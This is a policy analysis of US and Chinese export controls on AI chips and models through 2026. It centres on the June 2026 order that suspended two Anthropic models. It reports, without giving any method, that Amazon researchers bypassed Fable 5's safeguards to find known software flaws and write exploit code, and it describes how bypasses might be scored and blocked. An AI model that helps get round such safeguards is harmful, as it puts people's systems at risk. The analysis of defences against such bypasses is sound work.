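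If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. This is called a deemed export. An AI laboratory in San Francisco could need a licence before letting an engineer from India open a file that an American colleague can read without one.

BIS usually changes its requirements by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that certain transactions now need a licence. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 was probably such a letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

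Foreigners' use of software on American servers had not usually counted as an export. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was outside the regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of hosted programs, as long as the foreign user could not download them and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On this view, if a hospital in Jakarta sends a scan to a model in California and gets back a diagnosis, that would not usually be an export, because the chips and weights stay in California.

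Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might try to control in a hosted model. The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. The model's answers may also count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. It is far from clear that the regulations cover access to the running model itself.

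The second possibility could apply very widely. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a schematic for a missile guidance system is subject to control whether an engineer or a model produced it, and that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model. The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions about weapons to models from four American developers. Every model produced information that the separate rules on arms exports would probably cover, although nobody tested its accuracy by building anything. Developers can't easily filter such answers by customer, because the rules depend on who and where users are, and users can lie about both. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. If officials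 can object to a model because it might reveal something controlled, they may have legal grounds to restrict almost any capable model.

Congress has tried to make the government's authority over remote use explicit. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had let an earlier version lapse. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments, which are wary of broad American authority over an international service. Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover foreign use of hosted software.

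### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided countries into three tiers of access to AI. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted certain security measures.

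| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap | No licence for companies based there, on security conditions |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 per country for 2025–2027, with exceptions | Licence needed |
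| Third | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | BIS would normally refuse | BIS would normally refuse |

The framework set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Each second-tier country could import 790 million TPP over the three years. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A developer using all of them for a single training run, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would have needed about two months to perform 10^26 operations. A second-tier country could therefore have trained a model that was large by the standards of early 2025, but only by using its whole allowance, and frontier models would have advanced in the meantime.

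Countries and companies could get more chips than the cap allowed in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per company did not count towards the cap. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its country's allowance. Companies that passed security checks could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips. American cloud companies could build data centers in second-tier countries under a general approval, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country.

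The framework also controlled model weights for the first time, requiring licences to export those of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The second exemption made the control depend on the frontier premium, since the control would lapse for any model that open-weight developers had overtaken. Ordinary use through an API remained unrestricted, so a bank in Warsaw could have kept using an American model whose weights it could not obtain without a licence.

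Allies objected to their rankings. The plan put ten members of the European Union in the first tier and seventeen in the second, even though they share a single market, and the European Commission protested as soon as it came out. The terms for getting a higher cap were an offer to countries that had never been able to buy many chips, but they were closer to a threat for Poland, which had been buying chips freely and would face a new limit if it declined.

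BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, days before exporters had to comply with most of its requirements. It formally removed most of the framework, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The United States continued to rank countries case by case. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against selling certain chips to China with a review of each application. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted groups of countries to a favoured one. Changing the rules for one country at a time causes less collective protest than publishing a ranking of all countries, and it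 gives a government more room to ask each country for something in return.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence to sell such chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operated. But the same company could rent the chips at a data center in Malaysia and train its models there.

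A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such contracts by controlling the chips in the data center. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 760 H100s, to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites.

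An operator that bought chips for local customers can also need a licence if it later uses them to serve a large Chinese developer. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip exports. The sanction works because operators need new chips every few years, even when they own enough for their current customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia receives the same chips without one. If American companies own more of the computing power in these countries as a result, the US government will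 find it easier to order them to cut off a customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write a BIS rule before. The Treasury also runs American financial sanctions, so its involvement could make it easier to threaten chip restrictions and financial sanctions together.

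### The reported effect on Chinese developers

Before the rule, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, was reportedly seeking to rent chips from European neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had also agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China, but the company disputes the documents behind that report (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

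Within days of the rule's announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. According to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

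Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. One of the newspaper's sources said better American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. Z.ai has found a partial way round the chip shortage. In November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it said was as good as models about three or four times that size because of a new design.

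Longer gaps between Chinese releases would also hurt countries that the chip rule does not target. Suppose the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. The latest model is then seven months behind on average if a new one appears every six months, and ten months behind if a new one appears once a year. For a country excluded from American models, with AI at 10 per cent of output and frontier models doubling in usefulness each year, the longer gap raises the Cobb-Douglas loss from 4.0 to 5.6 per cent of output. The increase would be smaller if several developers released models at different times of year. Even so, American limits on China's chips somewhat strengthen an American threat to withhold models from Brazil or Indonesia.

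### China's draft controls

China may also restrict the export of its strongest models. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the export control catalogue, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell the listed technologies abroad, license them for use there or transfer control of them to a foreign owner.

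The draft bans some exports and requires licences for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on sensitive national data among the technologies that cannot be exported. According to Rong's Chinese-language article *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026), a model needs an export licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. The training threshold is the same as in the American framework. The ranking test will keep the controls on frontier models as models improve.

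Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. The draft would let officials use the catalogue to stop similar transfers without investigating each investment separately.

China's commerce ministry says the controls will not affect most ordinary uses. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through APIs, websites and apps, and technology that is already public would be exempt. A developer that wants to publish new weights would normally receive an automatic licence, according to *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Technology Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua.

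Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would therefore keep the models they have. Rong notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, but that their published versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also exempt because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because it is closed. Under the draft, Baidu would need a licence to give a foreign bank a copy to run on the bank's own servers, which Baidu couldn't later withdraw. The bank could use the same model through an API without a licence, but Baidu could cut off that access.

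Access to future open models is less certain. An automatic licence is easy to get while the government favours publication, but requiring one gives the government a chance to refuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report by Reuters that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise think open-weight models are a more politically exposed fallback than many people assume.

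The draft would also favor some recipients over others. Xie and Huang report that China would make some transfers easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and that a Chinese company could get automatic approval to run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad. American rules give a similar advantage to data centers owned by American companies. Both governments are more willing to approve exports when one of their own companies keeps control of the equipment.

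### How the layers compare

| Layer | How soon a refusal hurts | How precisely it can target | Whether the controller can undo it | Main leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Months or years, because installed chips keep working | Countries and buyers, but chips can be resold | Sales can resume, but lost building time does not come back | Smuggling and front companies |
| Rented computing power | As soon as a host ends service; the US rule allowed 90 days | Customers, by the location of their parent company | Quickly, if the host still has room | Hidden ownership, and contracts below the threshold |
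| Weights | At once for a new transfer, never for existing copies | Recipients, until one of them passes the file on | A refusal, yes; a release, no | Theft and publication |
| Use of a running model | Within hours | Single accounts, if the provider knows who its customers are | Within hours, though customers may have left | Relays through other countries, and distillation |

A control on chips, model weights or remote use can fail if the target country still has access to one of the others. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. The US government therefore has a reason to restrict the use of models even when its main concern is hardware. A country that loses access to an American API but has plenty of chips can run the best open-weight model itself, so a government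 that wants the API restriction to be effective also needs to limit the country's chips.

Chip controls suit a government that wants to keep a competitor behind for years. They are less useful for winning a quick concession, because the target feels little at first and may start building its own chips before the shortage becomes serious. Cutting off remote access to a model does damage the same day, and the government can restore it as soon as the target gives in. This makes it the best of the three controls for coercion, but also the one for which the US government's legal authority is most doubtful. Unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, an order against all foreign use of a model will be open to challenge in court, though foreign customers could lose access long before a judge ruled.

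## How the US government intervened in access to models in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government used this doubtful authority to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models. In response, the company switched both models off for everyone. The government and Anthropic had already been fighting for months over who sets the terms for military use of AI. On 2 June, President Trump had set up a voluntary review of new models. By July, officials were reportedly choosing which companies could use those models first.

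### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

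In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Neither side disputes these facts, which appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

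Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not access the model once it was running on a national security system. The Pentagon was therefore less vulnerable to a sudden cut-off than an ordinary API customer is, although it presumably still needed Anthropic for newer versions.

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a national security label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, and bar it from working with the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

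The Pentagon was well placed to make this threat. Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so he expected the military to manage without Claude. Anthropic told a court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

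Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Immediately after announcing the ban, the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". According to MeriTalk, the ruling also covered eight other agencies. It left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

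A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

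The judges applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about the facts. Lin found no basis for the fear of sabotage, while the majority in Washington found it reasonable. Unless a higher court changes either ruling, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

### The executive order of 2 June

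Trump signed an executive order on new AI models on 2 June, less than two weeks after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order concerns models with advanced cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

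Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

Officials had 60 days to design the process, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. But Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

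### How a bar on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

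The order restricted access by citizenship, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign countries. A provider can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but this does not reveal their citizenship. If an Indian engineer and an American engineer shared an office in Chicago, Anthropic had to refuse the Indian engineer but could serve the American. Their employer's software might also send both engineers' requests through a single account without identifying who wrote each one.

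Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It had hundreds of millions of users and no time to check their passports. Within hours, it disabled both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the order did not mention. Its older models stayed available.

Although the models were easy to switch off, deciding which users should keep access was difficult, and more so because the export rule was based on citizenship rather than location.

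### The two accounts of the facts

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on the Friday that Lutnick sent the letter, according to PBS.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the danger as equivalent to a working cyber weapon. He said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, which left export controls as a last resort.

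Anthropic replied that the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few simple, known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It did not mention having refused a request to fix or withdraw the model.

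Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could have got the same help without the bypass by running a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 itself.

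The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company wanted its product back on sale. However, more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

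The disagreement is partly about what a bypass proves. Officials could reasonably worry that someone who got past the safeguards once might do so again and reach more dangerous abilities. Anthropic pointed out that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of such abilities. It also thinks no developer can currently make a model immune to every bypass, so requiring this would halt all new releases.

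No agreed scale existed for judging how serious a bypass was. After the order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first two.

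### Whether the law allowed it

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis three days after the order, before the letter was public. He thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike in its earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. How well the law fits depends on whether the government was trying to control the model's weights, its answers or all remote use of it.

The best fit, a control on the weights, would have applied only to the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Over time it would also make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

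A ban on dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, fits less closely and would still have let a foreign accountant use Fable for spreadsheets. To justify excluding all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute.

The order stretched the law most by covering all remote use of a running model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), written after the letter's contents became known, identifies the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on, neither of which easily fits the order.

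One provision lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department had apparently never used it before. The legal definition of technology requires that it be necessary to make or use some other item, but Lutnick did not say what that item was for the models. He also treated use through an API as a release of technology, although the department still had advice on its website that using software remotely was not an export.

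The other provision lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. In Mayer Brown's view, Fable's abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern. But the order required a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, and nobody had used the provision that way before.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress also questioned the order. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called it a significant new application of export controls. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, which probably left little for a court to decide. A government can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks with little risk that a judge will rule on it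 in that time.

### The return of the two models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick gave no exemption for Fable 5.

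The government thus restored access to the version with fewer safeguards before the one whose safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed. This makes sense if officials trusted the organisations on the list more than they trusted Fable's filters. As a result, only customers that the US government had approved could use Anthropic's best model for a few days.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the other members, including those abroad, of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that repair critical software.

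To get this result, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to warn officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research.

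It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic conceded under pressure. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and publicly supported a legal power to block unsafe models. However, it wanted clear standards and a fair procedure for using that power, and the settlement included neither. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

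### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, news broke that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

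OpenAI agreed. It planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He hoped to release the model to the public a couple of weeks later. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, companies and partners abroad, including people who defend computer systems.

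The government had only made a request, so it did not need the disputed export law. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. A developer in that position may find it safer to agree to a voluntary limit than to refuse. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and it had its own reasons to cooperate on cybersecurity.

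In July, CNBC reported that the arrangement was spreading. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The new system reportedly centred on Gold Eagle, a programme the government had just launched. Quartz, citing the same report, describes it as a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models.

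The White House denied that it approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that officials called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources disagreed. Both could be partly right. The executive order lets developers choose partners together with the government. A developer is legally free to ignore the government's preferences, but one that wants to avoid another letter has good reason to follow them.

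The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished in September. That month, companies were trying to become trusted partners without knowing how the government chose them, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Keeping the framework secret also helps the companies that have already seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, while a small one has to guess. A company that is refused early access also cannot show that officials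 broke the rules if it has never seen them.

The Commerce Department has not published a general rule for frontier models, and in November it removed its entry for model weights. If the government wants to restrict a model again, it will therefore most likely send another letter to a single company or make another request before a launch.

### The June order as a test of leverage

The June order affected both foreign countries and Anthropic, and the government might have wanted to influence either. It met the four conditions for leverage much better with Anthropic than with foreign countries.

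| Condition | Foreign countries | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The target loses a lot | Mostly no, because users went back to the models of a few days before | Yes, its two best products were off the market |
| The controller loses little | Partly, because Americans lost the models too | Largely yes, because Anthropic bore the lost sales |
| The refusal is selective | No | Yes, the letter went to one company |
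| The threat ends if the target complies | No published demand to comply with | Yes, access returned after Anthropic changed its safeguards |

Foreign users had had access to the models for only three days, and they could return to Opus 4.8 or buy a comparable model from another American developer. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a country that produces $1 trillion a year would have lost about $5 million over the 19 days, assuming that AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of its output, all its AI users had already moved to Fable, and their fallback was 10 per cent less productive. Even if AI's share were 2 per cent, the loss would have been about $110 million.

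Organisations that defend computer networks had more to lose. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. An economy-wide average does not show this kind of harm, because an attack on a single power company can cost far more than the lost work.

The shutdown also hurt the United States. The order conflicted with a programme Trump had created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the embargo damaged hopes of exporting American AI. By the end of June even Sacks, who had defended the order, was warning against restricting access to the country's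 most advanced models (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

The episode shows that a government can cut off the whole world's access to a frontier model in an evening. Leverage also requires other countries to believe the cutoff will last, and they can doubt that if the government has to cut off its own banks and hospitals to deny the model to foreign ones.

The limits on GPT-5.6 avoided this difficulty because the government could decide who got the model before anyone had it, rather than having to remove foreign users from a public service. Twenty organisations are easy to check, and everyone else has to wait. Approving partners in advance is therefore far more selective than the June order, but it works only until the developer releases the model to the public.

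### Coercion, poor procedure or retaliation

The evidence best supports the view that officials had a real safety concern and handled it badly. Jassy raised the concern, officials contacted Anthropic and Lutnick sent the letter, all on the same day. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. If the government had approved Fable before its release, officials also reversed their judgement within days.

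The order also did not match the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The order also stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on a fix. A better procedure would have been to give the company written evidence, have CAISI test the bypass on several models, and set a short deadline for a fix. Flaws that other public models could also find would not have become much more dangerous over a weekend, though officials may have thought they had no time for these steps.

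Political retaliation is also plausible, because the same administration had tried to punish Anthropic a few months earlier. Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. In August Lin found that the decisions made in February and March by Trump, Hegseth and the agencies that followed them were retaliation, but her finding does not show why Lutnick acted in June.

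Several facts count against retaliation as the main motive. The complaint came from a large investor in Anthropic, and that investor had little to gain from inventing a problem. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that a week after the order, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". The government lifted the controls within three weeks, but it was still defending the Pentagon's designation in court in the autumn. It also restricted OpenAI, though it had no comparable dispute with that company. However, it made a request to OpenAI before that company's launch, while it issued Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after the model had launched. Hostility may therefore have made officials harsher towards Anthropic, even if it did not prompt them to act in the first place.

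Coercion of other countries is the least supported explanation. The government published no demand, and it could not have rewarded one country for giving in while withholding the models from others, because Anthropic had switched them off everywhere. Several European governments and the EU did join Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, in late June. The timing fits a bargain over access, but it also fits negotiations begun long before, and the EU was still waiting for Mythos after it signed.

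US officials could make demands privately, and could do so more easily now than in June. When a foreign bank or ministry wants to become a trusted partner, they can ask its government for something in return. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether a refusal was over weak security or a tax dispute.

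## What governments and companies could demand in return for access

Depending on their goals, US officials could ask a foreign government for many things in return for letting its banks or ministries use a frontier model. Governments and companies have already used control over AI for at least six purposes. Most of these cases involve chips, because the United States has restricted chips for years and began restricting models only in 2026.

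| Aim | How control over access serves it | Best instance | Real or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a rival | Deny it chips or models, whatever it offers in return | US chip controls on China | Real, for chips |
| Win trade or security concessions | Grant access in return for goods, investment or promises | Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States as part of chip deals | Real, for chips |
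| Align other countries' rules and suppliers | Make access depend on their laws or on whom they buy from | Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips after US pressure | Real, for chips |
| Extract revenue | Charge for permission to sell | Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China | Real, for chips |
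| Weaken competitors | Refuse them a model, or keep their own models out of a market | Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf | Real, for models |
| Reward or punish domestic political actors | Favour friendly companies and shut out critics | The government banned federal use of Anthropic's products, which a judge found to be retaliation | Real, but the government withheld its custom, not a model |

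Some of these aims conflict. A government that wants revenue or a concession must be willing to sell, and selling undermines any attempt to slow the same buyer down. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, attributes the instability of US export policy to a similar conflict. Strict controls cost American chip companies billions of dollars in Chinese sales, and the United States relies on those companies for its technological lead. The rules have therefore swung between strict and lax, which let China stockpile equipment lawfully.

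Even the attempt to slow China has had disputed results. Another article in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening chip controls failed to secure a lasting American lead and may have helped China catch up. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But these figures don't show how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, and Moonshot's forecast of slower releases suggests that chip shortages do hold developers back.

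A government can also help its companies by keeping foreign models out of the home market. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks the United States is moving towards a ban on Chinese models. The stated reason is security, but a ban would also protect American AI developers, much as high tariffs protect American carmakers from Chinese electric cars. It would hurt other American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

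### What the United States has traded chips for

The best-known exchange involved chips and magnets. In 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. China had meanwhile stopped exporting rare earths, the metals in many powerful magnets, in retaliation for US tariffs. In July the US government assured Nvidia it would get its licences. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, according to The Japan Times.

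China's commerce ministry disagreed, saying that the United States had already lifted the restrictions covered by the deal and had approved the H20 separately (Wang, 2025, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*). If Lutnick's account is right, China had much of the leverage, because the United States relaxed a security control to get materials its manufacturers needed.

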